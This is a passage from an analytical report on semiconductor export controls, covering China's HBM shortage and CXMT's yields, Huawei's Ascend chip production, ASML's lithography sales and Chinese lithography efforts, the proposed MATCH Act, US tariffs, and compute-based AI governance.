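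Some HBM still reached China after the deadline. The rule exempts memory already attached to a processor, because separate controls cover the processor. Patel and colleagues allege that two Asian suppliers, CoAsia and Faraday, used this exemption to ship nonworking chips with good HBM attached, which buyers could remove. They believed that the trade had stopped by September 2025, after they exposed it. Epoch AI, a research group, still includes smuggled memory in its 2026 estimates but calls that part highly speculative. It infers the volume from unusual jumps in the two suppliers' revenue and an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte.

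### What Chinese factories make

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, is the country's best hope of replacing foreign HBM. CXMT had 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). It therefore has plenty of wafers, but has found it harder to turn them into HBM.

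CXMT aimed to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT had not placed orders for mass production. In January, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) had already warned of delays, which it attributed to technical problems and official pressure to use Chinese suppliers. China's own policy therefore accounts for some of the delay, so not all of it can be credited to the American controls.

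In August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation after HBM3. In late October, Reuters's sources said that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E met specifications, against about 70% at SK Hynix, and that in tests it performed more like HBM3. They expected limited production within two months. The two reports disagree about whether production had already begun, perhaps because one includes samples for customers and the other includes only memory for sale.

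CXMT is going ahead because Chinese chip designers will pay for almost any HBM they can get. At a yield of 25%, CXMT gets 12 or 13 stacks from a wafer that could have supplied 50, while SK Hynix would get 35. Few companies would start selling a product at that yield if customers could buy a better one. The low yield also leaves CXMT room to improve quickly, since reaching 70% would nearly triple its output from the same number of wafers.

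Estimates of how many wafers CXMT uses for HBM differ by a factor of two. Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis figures in which the number grows from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Borecraft puts the amount shifting to HBM3 at about 60,000 a month, a fifth of CXMT's output. Both estimates count wafers, not working stacks, so CXMT could produce very little finished memory even if the higher estimate is right.

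Other Chinese companies add little to CXMT's HBM output. JHICC makes HBM2E on a small scale, mainly for testing and niche uses, according to TrendForce. Epoch AI assumes that a third company, XMC, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT. In *China's memory giants have a record year*, Downing (2026) concluded in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei is selling chips with what it calls its own HBM, but TrendForce notes that Huawei has not disclosed where or how the memory is made.

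#### Tools for stacking

Export controls still let China buy equipment for many of the steps in stacking memory chips. Epoch AI lists the machines that etch vertical holes, fill them with metal, grind the wafers, cut them and bond the layers. The United States controls exports of the filling machines. It also restricts etching machines from the American company Lam Research, but China can still buy similar ones from Tokyo Electron in Japan. There are no controls on cutting and bonding machines, and few on grinding machines. CXMT also stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024.

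Analysts disagree about what holds CXMT back. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* expected a lack of advanced equipment to keep slowing Chinese HBM while the controls held. Tom's Hardware warned that stacking and packaging could limit supply even if CXMT made good dies. CXMT can probably solve a stacking problem with practice and machines it is free to buy, but the controls on etching and other advanced chipmaking tools will hold it back for longer if the main problem is in the dies.

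### How memory limits Huawei's chips

Huawei designs more AI chips than any other Chinese company, and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes most of the processors for them. Patel and colleagues calculated in September 2025 that SMIC could make enough processors for more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it used all its advanced capacity for them. They expected CXMT to make only about 2 million stacks of HBM that year, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. On those figures, excluding chips that use foreign HBM, Huawei could make only about 5% as many chips as its processor supply would allow.

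Epoch AI later estimated Huawei's 2026 production by working out how many chips each source of memory could support:

| Source of memory | Chip | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |
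| Total | | 1,500,000 |

The stockpile figure comes from subtracting the memory Huawei used from the memory it received. Thirteen million stacks of 16 gigabytes hold 208 million gigabytes, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% of that, or about 166 million, went to Huawei. By the end of 2025 Huawei had made roughly 300,000 older chips with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 gigabytes each. If a fifth of the memory was wasted in packaging, those chips used about 122 million gigabytes. The remaining 45 million would be enough for another 280,000 910Cs at the same rate of waste. Memory smuggled in 2025 accounts for the other 150,000.

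Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million chips agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report of Huawei's plans. It is well above Patel and colleagues' forecast that Huawei could not make 1 million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. The main difference is the 950PR, which Huawei designed to work without HBM. Without the 950PR, Epoch AI's estimate is 750,000, which fits the earlier forecast. The two estimates are not independent, though, because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for both the stockpile and CXMT's wafers.

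The 950PR is a clever way around the controls, but its memory is slower. The chip moves 1.6 terabytes of data a second, half as much as the older 910C and 40% as much as the 950DT. Huawei sells it for processing users' prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little data from memory. Generating the answer requires the chip to read much of the model from memory again for every few characters, so Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT. Counting all 1.5 million chips as equal would therefore understate the effect of the controls.

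Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM now looks high. Each 950DT in its model uses four stacks, so those chips need at least 960,000 working stacks. That is hard to reconcile with Downing's finding in late November that no Chinese maker had reached volume production. Either Huawei made fewer of these chips, or it got more of its memory from smugglers or an undisclosed partner.

#### Signs of scarcity

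China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months before. Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000. The price of Huawei's 950PR, which has no HBM, also rose, by about a third, but the increase from 60,000 to 80,000 yuan took most of the year. Cambricon, a smaller rival, raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%.

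In September Huawei brought forward its next chip, the 960DT, to the first quarter of 2027, but cut the largest system it plans to build with it from 15,488 chips to 4,096. Xu Zhijun, one of its rotating chairmen, admitted that capacity was too tight to meet demand even within China, according to 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026). Experts quoted there blamed HBM for the smaller system, although connecting 15,000 chips is difficult for other reasons too.

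In early December Huawei asked prospective buyers of the 960DT to find their own HBM, which suggests that it does not have a good supply. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*, reports that Huawei researchers will present a custom design in February with a connection twice as wide as HBM4's. A wider connection can carry the same amount of data with each wire running more slowly, which could suit a maker of slower memory, but a research presentation is still far from mass production.

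China's HBM shortage should ease as CXMT improves. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. By then, weaker processors may limit Huawei more than memory does.

### Separating policy from demand

HBM is scarce worldwide, so Chinese companies would have struggled to buy enough of it even without the controls. Patel and colleagues' figure of 5 million chips is an upper limit, not a forecast of what Huawei would have made. Five million 910Cs need 40 million stacks of HBM, and Huawei would have had to outbid Nvidia and other customers for them.

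The price Chinese buyers pay is better evidence. If the controls had no effect, Chinese companies would pay about as much for HBM as anyone else, however scarce it was. Reuters' sources say it can cost several times more through unofficial channels. Some of that gap may exist because Nvidia's long-term contracts give it lower prices than a new customer would get. But a new customer outside China can at least deal directly with SK Hynix, without paying smugglers for the risk they take.

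China's negotiators also behaved as if the controls mattered. Patel and colleagues report that in the 2025 trade talks China asked the United States to relax its limits on HBM, but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. There is less evidence that the controls created China's HBM industry. CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, possibly before the rule existed, although Chinese companies could already see it coming.

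A laboratory could resolve part of the uncertainty by opening a few dozen 950DTs and identifying the memory inside, as an earlier teardown did when it found Samsung and SK Hynix stacks in the 910C. Sales figures from CXMT would also help if the company reported HBM separately from other DRAM. Without such evidence, analysts can't tell whether a rise in Huawei's output comes from improved Chinese manufacturing or more effective smuggling. Governments would have reason to tighten controls on stacking tools in the first case and to spend more on enforcement in the second.

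For the American plants, the most useful evidence would be the plans that Micron and SK Hynix gave the Commerce Department when they applied for grants, including what they expected to build without a grant. Wafer output from each site would show whether Idaho adds to Micron's production or replaces expansion in Taiwan and Japan. The next fall in memory prices will be an even better test. SK Hynix shelved M15X during the last fall, and if Micron keeps building in New York through the next one, demand will no longer explain the construction.

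## What moved lithography production

Demand for AI chips has raised the output of lithography machines more than any government policy has. Export controls have mainly changed who gets the machines. ASML has never delivered an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to China, but Chinese chipmakers have bought its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines in record amounts, and a Chinese company has started to make a few of its own.

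ASML recorded sales of 48 EUV machines in 2025, up from 44 in 2024 (ASML, *Financial performance*). It had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, which would total 69%. Customers keep raising their forecasts, and *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) suggests that even this expansion will be too small. ASML has begun discussing orders for 2030, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026).

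### Why wavelength matters

A simple formula gives the smallest feature that a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

For closely spaced lines, the smallest feature is the width of one line. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the machine's lenses or mirrors can focus on the wafer. The factor k₁ covers everything else, such as the light-sensitive film and the angle of the lighting. For closely spaced lines, k₁ cannot go below 0.25, and a good factory gets it down to about 0.3.

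The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers. They are called immersion machines because they hold a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture from about 0.93 to 1.35. With k₁ at 0.3, an immersion machine prints lines about 43 nanometers wide (0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35), and a dry one about 62. A standard EUV machine has an aperture of only 0.33, but its light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, so it prints lines about 12 nanometers wide (0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33). ASML's newest EUV machines have an aperture of 0.55 and print lines about 7 nanometers wide.

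These widths do not match the names of chip generations, which stopped describing real dimensions long ago. The finest lines in a 28-nanometer process are about 45 nanometers wide, so an immersion machine can print them in one exposure. The finest lines are about 20 nanometers wide in a 7-nanometer process and about 15 in a 5-nanometer process, and only an EUV machine can print either in one exposure.

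### Printing finer lines with older machines

A chipmaker without EUV can split one layer into several exposures. It prints every second line, etches those lines into the wafer, recoats the wafer and prints the missing lines in the gaps. Two exposures cut the 43 nanometers to about 21, which is nearly enough for a 7-nanometer process. Four cut it to about 11. Another method prints once and then builds thin walls on both sides of each line, which doubles the number of lines. It needs fewer exposures, but more etching and extra steps to trim the lines.

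The lithography machines themselves add less to the cost than one might expect. heise online's *Lithography systems* puts the price of a standard EUV machine at €160 million to €180 million. Suppose an EUV machine costs €170 million and exposes 220 wafers an hour, while an immersion DUV machine costs €75 million and exposes 330. To print one layer on 100 wafers an hour, a factory needs about €77 million of EUV capacity, or about €45 million of DUV capacity if the layer takes two exposures and €91 million if it takes four. DUV is therefore cheaper for two exposures, and TSMC used it for its first 7-nanometer chips.

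Most of the penalty for repeated exposures comes from the extra processing steps and from spoiled chips. The factory has to coat, etch and clean the wafer again for each exposure, and each new set of lines has to fit between the earlier ones. If each exposure has a 99.5% chance of leaving a chip intact, a chip with ten fine layers has a 95% chance of surviving with one exposure per layer, but only an 82% chance with four. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told analysts in July that memory makers were replacing repeated DUV exposures with single EUV ones because EUV was more cost-effective, according to Tom's Hardware.

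Defects cause the greatest losses in the large chips that AI needs. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC's 7-nanometer process has about 0.14 defects per square centimeter, around double the rate of TSMC's comparable processes. If defects fall at random, the share of good chips is e^(−defect density × chip area). For a phone chip of one square centimeter, that share is 87% at SMIC and 93% at TSMC. For an AI chip of six square centimeters, it is 43% at SMIC and 66% at TSMC, so TSMC gets about 50% more good chips from the same number of wafers.

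### The controls, from 2019 to 2025

The Dutch government has blocked exports of EUV machines to China since 2019. SMIC had ordered one the year before, but under American pressure the government didn't renew ASML's export licence, and ASML never delivered the machine.

Chinese companies could still buy any DUV machine until 2023. On September 1 of that year, the Netherlands began requiring a licence for the NXT:2000i and newer immersion models. In October, the United States extended its controls to some older models, including the NXT:1980Di, when the buyer was an advanced chip factory. The Dutch government revoked part of a licence for two of the newer models at the start of 2024 and took over licensing of the older ones that September.

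In October 2025, ASML could still sell its NXT:1980Di machine to China as long as the buyer was not an advanced factory, according to heise online. But chipmakers can use that machine to make 28-nanometer chips with one exposure or 7-nanometer chips with several. A rule based on the buyer therefore works only if officials know what each factory makes and whether it passes machines on to another one. Officials don't need this information to enforce the EUV ban, because it covers every buyer.

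None of these rules ended ASML's maintenance work in China. In March 2025 the company disclosed plans to replace its Beijing repair centre with a better one, although the South China Morning Post noted earlier reports that the Dutch government might limit repairs.

| Year | New limits on lithography | ASML's machine sales to China | Best process at SMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | US controls on advanced chip factories | €2.2 billion (14%) | 7 nm, in a simple mining chip |
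| 2023 | Dutch licences for newer immersion models | €6.4 billion (29%) | 7 nm, in a Huawei phone |
| 2024 | Licences partly revoked; older models added | €8.9 billion (41%) | 7 nm, in phone and AI chips |
| 2025 | No new ban on whole classes of machines | €8.1 billion (33%) | N+3, in a Huawei phone |
| 2026 | MATCH Act before Congress | About €9 billion forecast, including servicing (20%) | N+3 |

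### ASML's sales to China

The percentages for 2022 to 2025 are China's share of ASML's machine sales, excluding servicing. Counterpoint Research's *ASML’s 2024 Revenue Hits Record High, Logic Segment to Lead in 2025* gives the shares for 2023 and 2024, and ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026* gives the share for 2025. The amounts in euros are these shares multiplied by ASML's total machine sales.

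ASML's sales to China nearly tripled in the year the Dutch DUV controls began. China's share rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, when the new licences came into force, according to Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026). The obvious explanation is that Chinese companies bought ahead of the rules, but ASML's managers said in January 2026 that Chinese sales had been high because the company was working through old orders from the pandemic years, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

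Old orders probably explain a good part of the 2023 jump, since other customers were delaying deliveries then, which freed machines for China. They explain less of the later sales to China. ASML forecast in July 2025 that China would provide about 25% of that year's sales, but it provided 33%. ASML knew its own backlog, so most of the difference must have come from new orders or from customers who wanted their machines sooner.

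By 2026, China's share of ASML's sales had fallen much more than the sales themselves, because ASML's sales to other customers had grown so fast. When ASML forecast total sales of €34 billion to €39 billion for the year, it expected about 20% to come from China. It still expected 20% in October, after raising the forecast to between €43 billion and €45 billion, which lifts the implied sales to China from about €7 billion to about €9 billion. Those sales peaked in 2024 at €10.2 billion, including servicing, so the 2026 figure would be only about an eighth lower, although China's share has nearly halved.

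Quarterly sales are too erratic to show a policy's effect. China accounted for 14% of ASML's sales in the second quarter of 2026 and 23% in the third, according to 凤凰网's *23%营收来自中国！阿斯麦反对DUV禁令* (2026). *Les ventes d’ASML en Chine bondissent de 109 %* (Rochefort, 2026) reports that ASML's sales in China more than doubled between those quarters. Chinese buyers may have been rushing to buy before Congress could pass the MATCH Act, but a few dozen machines delivered a month earlier or later could also explain the increase.

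ASML's research spending rose by 9% to €4.7 billion in 2025, although its machine sales to China fell by about 9%. So far the controls haven't left the company short of money for research, as critics feared they would. The AI boom made up for the lost sales, so the result might have been different in a weaker market.

### What Chinese chipmakers can print

SMIC makes the Kirin 9030 processor for Huawei's phones on N+3, its most advanced process. The research firm TechInsights examined the chip in late 2025 and found that N+3 packs transistors more densely than SMIC's 7-nanometer process but clearly less densely than the 5-nanometer processes of TSMC and Samsung. TSMC began mass production at 5 nanometers in 2020, so SMIC was more than five years behind. By late 2025, TSMC was starting production at 2 nanometers.

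SMIC makes all its advanced chips on ASML's DUV machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The controls therefore left SMIC with the equipment it needed for 7-nanometer chips but made further progress expensive, because each new generation needs more exposures per layer and SMIC can't switch to EUV as its competitors did.

It is hard to say how far SMIC would have got with the EUV machine it ordered. TSMC and Samsung needed years of practice with early EUV machines before they could mass-produce chips with them, and SMIC was only starting 14-nanometer production in 2019. But SMIC has since reached N+3 with DUV, so it would very likely have made better chips, and more of them per wafer, if it could have bought EUV machines for seven years.

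### Chinese lithography machines

#### Immersion DUV

In July 2026 China began producing its own immersion DUV machines. Potkin (2026), reporting for Reuters, identified the maker as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company that has absorbed teams from two earlier Chinese lithography firms, Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The plan was for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC and the memory maker CXMT among the first customers. According to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026), Aishengna had delivered the first five by the end of July, and chipmakers were testing them.

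ASML's shares fell more than 8% on the first report of the machines, which seems a large drop for only five machines. ASML installs about 130 immersion machines in a typical year and has an estimated 98.7% of the market. The *Financial Times* compared Yuliangsheng's design with a machine that ASML introduced in 2008. Aishengna has not disclosed how fast its machines work or how accurately they align one exposure with the next. For repeated exposure, alignment accuracy matters even more than resolution. Even ASML's best immersion machines have alignment errors of up to 2.5 nanometers, an eighth of the width of a 20-nanometer line.

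Aishengna also depends on imports, including many critical parts from Japan. Late component deliveries limited production to about five machines this year. If Japan restricted the parts it supplies, the plan for 20 machines in 2027 would be at risk.

Earlier Chinese announcements are a reason for caution about the new machines. SMEE announced a 28-nanometer immersion machine in 2023 but never put it into a factory, and its best machine in production is a dry model for 90-nanometer chips. But the new machines have at least reached customers, who have a reason to stick with them because, since the end of 2025, Chinese chipmakers have had to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers.

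In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted commercial-scale Chinese immersion DUV in the mid-2030s. ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) compared the forecast with the news a month later. Five machines on trial are not commercial-scale production, though some commentators concluded that forecasters had been far too pessimistic about China. The forecast would look wrong if Aishengna delivered its 20 machines in 2027 and chipmakers used them for ordinary orders, although ASML would still be making more than six times as many.

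#### EUV

China is much further from building its own EUV machine. In December 2025, Reuters described a prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory that produced EUV light but had not yet exposed a wafer. More than 3,000 researchers reportedly work on the program, with Huawei coordinating. The government wants the machine to produce chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

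The light source alone is a serious obstacle. ASML's machines fire a laser at droplets of molten tin, turning them into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Their sources deliver about 600 watts. A group at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with an electrical discharge. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt source that it says has 90% Chinese parts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*).

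The power of the light source affects how long each wafer takes to expose, because the light-sensitive film needs a fixed amount of energy. A wafer that takes 10 seconds at 600 watts takes a minute at 100 watts and nearly seven minutes at 15. The source also has to supply that light evenly, day and night, for months, and running one for an afternoon in a laboratory does not show that it can.

Langdao Silex expects to sell its source within three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts interviewed in South Korea doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that controls are pointless. The experts' estimate and the 2030 target are closer than they look, because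 a government willing to pay any price could make a few thousand chips on a slow, unreliable machine years before a company could make millions of them at a profit.

### Delay or substitution

The evidence suggests that the controls delayed China, as their supporters say, and also drove it to build its own machines, as their critics say. The two effects applied to different machines and different years.

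The EUV ban has caused a long delay. It has been in force for seven years, and China will need at least several more to replace the machines it could have bought in 2019. The DUV controls caused a much shorter delay, because China bought about €23 billion worth of ASML machines between 2023 and 2025, nearly all of them DUV. China is also closer to a substitute for DUV, since immersion DUV is a technology from the 2000s.

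The Chinese government wanted its own lithography industry long before these controls. It set up SMEE in 2002 and put lithography into a national research program later that decade. The controls changed the incentives of customers such as SMIC, which had no commercial reason to test an inferior Chinese machine while it could count on ASML. Yuliangsheng was founded in 2022 and Aishengna in August 2023, the month before the Dutch licences took effect. That timing fits the critics' account, but it would also fit a government that was raising spending on every part of the chip industry.

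Technical difficulty seems to matter more than motive in how far China has replaced foreign equipment. Chinese suppliers provided over 40% of the etching and deposition equipment that Chinese factories bought in 2025, but only 18% of the lithography equipment, most of it for older chips and packaging. Lithography has faced some of the strictest controls, so if controls were the main force behind substitution, the Chinese share should be higher there. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese chipmakers could still buy plenty of DUV machines from ASML and had less reason to wait for Chinese ones.

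#### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, in its softened form, would restrict DUV sales to China and require American permission for servicing. The limits on servicing could do more damage than the limits on sales because they would affect machines China already has. If a chipmaker had 300 immersion machines and each year lost a tenth of those remaining for lack of parts, it would have 219 after three years. Aishengna's planned output for 2026 and 2027 would replace only 25 of the 81 lost machines. Chinese factories have been preparing for limits on servicing by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the gray market, which would probably slow their losses if ASML stopped servicing their machines.

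*ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development of competing machines. At the same time, Fouquet said that Chinese lithography makers had made no significant progress and lacked the drive to compete. ASML has a commercial interest in both statements, but they are consistent. If Chinese makers lack drive because their customers can still buy from ASML, cutting those customers off would give the makers a reason to compete. The bill would then reduce Chinese chip output over the next few years but create a stronger Chinese competitor in the 2030s.

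The Dutch government opposes the bill's reach outside the United States. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on November 26 that he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop it (Ma 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). If the bill passes, he will ask the United States not to enforce it and consider countermeasures with the EU. The United States has more power over EUV machines than over DUV machines because EUV machines contain more American technology. A dispute over DUV could therefore end the Dutch cooperation that makes the existing controls work.

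### New lithography companies in the United States

American public money for lithography has gone into research that will not deliver a production machine soon. In December 2025 the Commerce Department signed a letter of intent to give xLight, a California start-up, up to $150 million in CHIPS Act money in return for shares. xLight wants to make EUV light with a free-electron laser, a particle accelerator that sends electrons through rows of magnets, which makes the electrons give off light. One accelerator could supply several lithography machines with more power than the current tin-droplet sources provide. The company planned to build a prototype in Albany, New York, and expose its first wafers by 2028.

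Even if this works, xLight will have only a light source. A lithography machine also needs Zeiss's mirrors and a stage that moves the wafer with nanometer precision. xLight plans to connect its laser to ASML's machines, and ASML already makes EUV light sources in the United States, at a San Diego company it bought in 2013. xLight's laser might let each machine print more wafers, which would help in a shortage, but it wouldn't reduce American dependence on ASML.

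Another start-up, Substrate, wants to replace ASML's machines altogether by printing with X-rays from a small accelerator. It raised $100 million in October 2025 from investors that included In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests for American intelligence agencies. Substrate said it would make chips in its own American factories by 2028. At the time it had shown fine test patterns, which are much easier to make than a working chip with dozens of layers.

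EUV's history suggests that this can take two decades. American national laboratories and a group of companies led by Intel started a joint EUV program in 1997, and chipmakers first sold chips made with EUV in 2019. The funding is also small, since the $150 million for xLight would pay for about ten days of ASML's research.

The Biden administration's larger project was an $825 million EUV research centre in Albany, where companies and universities could use ASML's machines. It would have trained engineers and tested ideas, but it would not have added a supplier. In August 2025 the Trump administration moved to take back $7.4 billion from Natcast, the nonprofit running the program.

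### Tariffs on lithography machines

Lithography machines normally enter the United States duty-free. The January chip tariff does not cover them, though President Trump could add them with a new proclamation. July's duties on goods from 60 economies could also apply to a machine without an exemption.

Because ASML is the only seller of EUV machines, an American chipmaker must either pay a duty on them or do without. Suppose a chip plant costs $20 billion, equipment makes up 70% of that, and lithography machines make up a quarter of the equipment cost, or $3.5 billion. A 25% duty on those machines would add $875 million, or 4.4% of the cost of the plant. If the 15% limit on chip tariffs that the United States promised the EU in 2025 also covers equipment, the duty would add at most $525 million. Chipmakers building plants in Taiwan or South Korea would not pay the American duty at either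 rate.

The government would also give back part of the duty it collected. Chip plants that qualify for the 35% investment tax credit can claim it on the cost of their equipment, which normally includes import duty. On $875 million in duty, a qualifying plant would get back $306 million and pay the remaining $569 million.

ASML keeps more than half of its revenue after production costs, so it could absorb part of a duty. But like Nvidia, it has little reason to offer American customers a discount while customers elsewhere want everything it can build.

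The threat of a tariff may already have discouraged some investment. ASML's annual report says that in 2025 some customers were wary of investing in major manufacturing sites because equipment might become much more expensive. The American share of ASML's machine sales fell from 17% in 2024 to 12% in 2025, or from about €3.7 billion to €2.9 billion, while Taiwan's share doubled to 22%. Intel was cutting its spending and TSMC was expanding at home in the same year, so the tariff threat explains at most part of the fall. Still, the fall is evidence against the claim that the threat was bringing chip factories to the United States that year, since a factory has to order its lithography machines well before it opens.

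A tariff might persuade ASML to move some final assembly to the United States, where it already makes parts in Connecticut and light sources in California. The move would not produce more machines unless Zeiss also made more mirrors.

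## What each tool does to governments' ability to govern AI

A government that controls a scarce component may gain leverage over a rival state, AI developers, or both. For example, the ban on selling EUV machines to China has held back Chinese chipmakers for seven years, but it gives American officials no say over what OpenAI does in California. A rule requiring OpenAI to report its largest training runs would apply to the company but would not limit China.

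### Why governments focus on compute

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Anyone with a copy of a dataset or an algorithm can send it abroad in minutes, but chips have to be shipped. Most later work starts from the argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024), which gives four reasons why compute is easier to control than data or algorithms. Large data centers are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. Sellers can withhold chips from particular buyers. Officials can count chips and measure their performance. Very few companies can make the chips.

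Counting chips is useful because the number a developer has limits what it can train. An H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, does about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and developers typically get about 40% of that in training. At that rate, a developer would need about eight years to do 10^26 operations with 1,000 H100s, but only 29 days with 100,000. An official who knows how many chips a site holds can estimate how large a model its owner could train there, without seeing any code.

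*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how states use economic networks to coerce each other. If most of a network's traffic passes through a few hubs, a state with legal power over a hub can watch the traffic or cut others off. One example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. American officials used its records to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. Export licensing offers the same two powers over chips, since applications show officials who is buying and refusals cut buyers off. The United States has the necessary legal power over Nvidia, but its power over ASML and SK Hynix depends partly on the Dutch and South Korean governments.

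Critics doubt that compute is a good guide to what an AI model can do. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take an eighth as many in two years, and a rule with a threshold fixed at 10^26 would miss it. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for such thresholds to work well.

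These criticisms weaken the case for fixed thresholds more than the case for leverage over a rival. Better algorithms also help the country with more chips, so they don't by themselves close the gap between two countries. Sastry and colleagues themselves raised a different worry, that governments could abuse control of compute to spy on companies or concentrate power.

### The gap between China and the United States

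Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centers. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that it has about as much compute as 81,000 H100s. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. If each site used all its chips at 40% of their peak, a training run of 10^27 operations would take about a year at Horinger and 25 days at Colossus 2.

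The estimate is also a test of how easily outsiders can detect compute. Cottier and Bye bought satellite images and identified the cooling units on each building. They worked out how much heat the building could remove from the type, size and number of units, and so how much power its servers could use. They found four buildings with enough cooling for AI chips, with a total capacity of 286 megawatts. Water vapor above a cooling tower and colored traces of moving fans suggested that buildings were in use. They then used Huawei's estimated sales to work out which chips were inside, and concluded that three of the buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips.

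Cottier and Bye's result is uncertain, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Satellite images also don't show which models Huawei trains or who rents its servers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China is using its compute unless sellers and data centers have to check who their customers are.

One pair of sites is a poor measure of two countries, but chip production shows a similar gap. Epoch AI's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 25 times less total compute than Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* implies a much wider gap, claiming that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. If Huawei were only 25 times behind, a hundredfold increase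 would put it well ahead of Nvidia's present output. Epoch AI's estimate is newer and is based on a detailed count of chips and memory, so it is probably more reliable.

The gap at Horinger will probably last for some years. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, about an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag in chip performance and efficiency to American export controls, though nobody knows how much smaller the gap would be without them.

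### Conditions on export licences

Export licences give the US government more information about how buyers use chips, and more control over that use, than any other trade tool. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a company that wants to sell H200s to China has to list any remote users based in eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran, or owned by companies based there. The company also has to report how many of the chips it has shipped to American customers. BIS needs that number to enforce the cap on sales to China, and it also gives the government a count of part of the domestic supply.

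The November rule on rented chips requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H200s. A training run of 10^26 operations would take around ten years on that many chips, so the limit leaves room for small customers but not for anyone training a large model. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips among linked data centers, and the rule still applies if a data center takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive.

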